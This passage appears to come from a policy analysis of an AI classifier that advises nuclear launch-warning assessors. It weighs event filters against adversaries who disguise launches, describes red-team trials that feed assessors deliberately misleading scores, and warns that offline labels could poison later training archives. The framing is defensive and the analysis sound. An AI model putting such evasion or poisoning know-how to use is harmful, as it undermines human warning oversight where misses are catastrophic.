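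**Filter that can discard events.** The case for a filter is better than it first looks. Suppose that assessors with a long list overlook 5 real launches in 1,000, that a shorter list would cut this to 1, and that the filter wrongly discards 2. With the filter, the total falls from 5 to 3. But suppose an opponent who knows the filter can disguise a launch so that the filter always discards it. If $a$ is the share of launches disguised in this way, the filter does better only if

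$$0.003(1-a) + a < 0.005,$$

which means that $a$ must be below about one in 500. Among routine launches it probably is. Among the launches in a surprise attack, the only ones for which a miss would be catastrophic, it could be close to 1.

A program can get most of the benefit by putting doubtful events at the bottom of the list and keeping them there. Randomly checking discarded events wouldn't solve the problem, because a 5 per cent check finds a given hidden launch only one time in 20, and perhaps too late. The verdict could change if events became too numerous for assessors to look at them all. A short written rule would then be the better candidate, because reviewers can state in full what it discards. Hruby and Miller cite experts who expect nuclear systems to use such rules because the consequences of failure are so high.

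Even if the adversary wrote every advisory score, the redesigned display would keep first looks on time except in very large bursts. The limits on false reports and dismissals would depend on how assessors react to scores chosen to mislead them. The program can test their reactions without knowing how an adversary would produce such scores. On a few shifts, a red team could replace some scores with the most misleading ones it can think of, such as a very low score for a simulated launch. If assessors wrongly dismissed none of 300 such launches, the true rate of wrongful dismissal would be below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

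A trial like this tests the assessors rather than the model, so its result would not depend on what the adversary could do to the classifier. That would make three of the four unsupported claims much less important. But the misleading scores would have to be rare, or the assessors would learn to expect them. If each of 20 assessors saw one every two weeks, collecting 300 would take 30 weeks, and the trial would still provide little evidence about behaviour in a real crisis.

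Acceptance therefore depends on judgements that an official can describe but not measure. An official who would be unwilling to defend the decision if the scores proved wrong should not sign. Since the classifier's benefit is modest, refusing to give it the advisory role would also be reasonable, and two careful officials could reach different decisions on the same case.

**Offline analysis.** A model that searches last month's events for ones assessors may have misjudged needs only ordinary test evidence. If an opponent deceives it, analysts miss a clue, but nobody on duty sees a wrong warning.

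Offline results can still affect the live system. If analysts use the model's answers to label events for the next training archive, a launch that the model wrongly calls harmless enters the archive as a harmless event, and the next version learns the mistake. The simplest protection is to let the offline model add events for people to review, but never remove an event or settle a label by itself.
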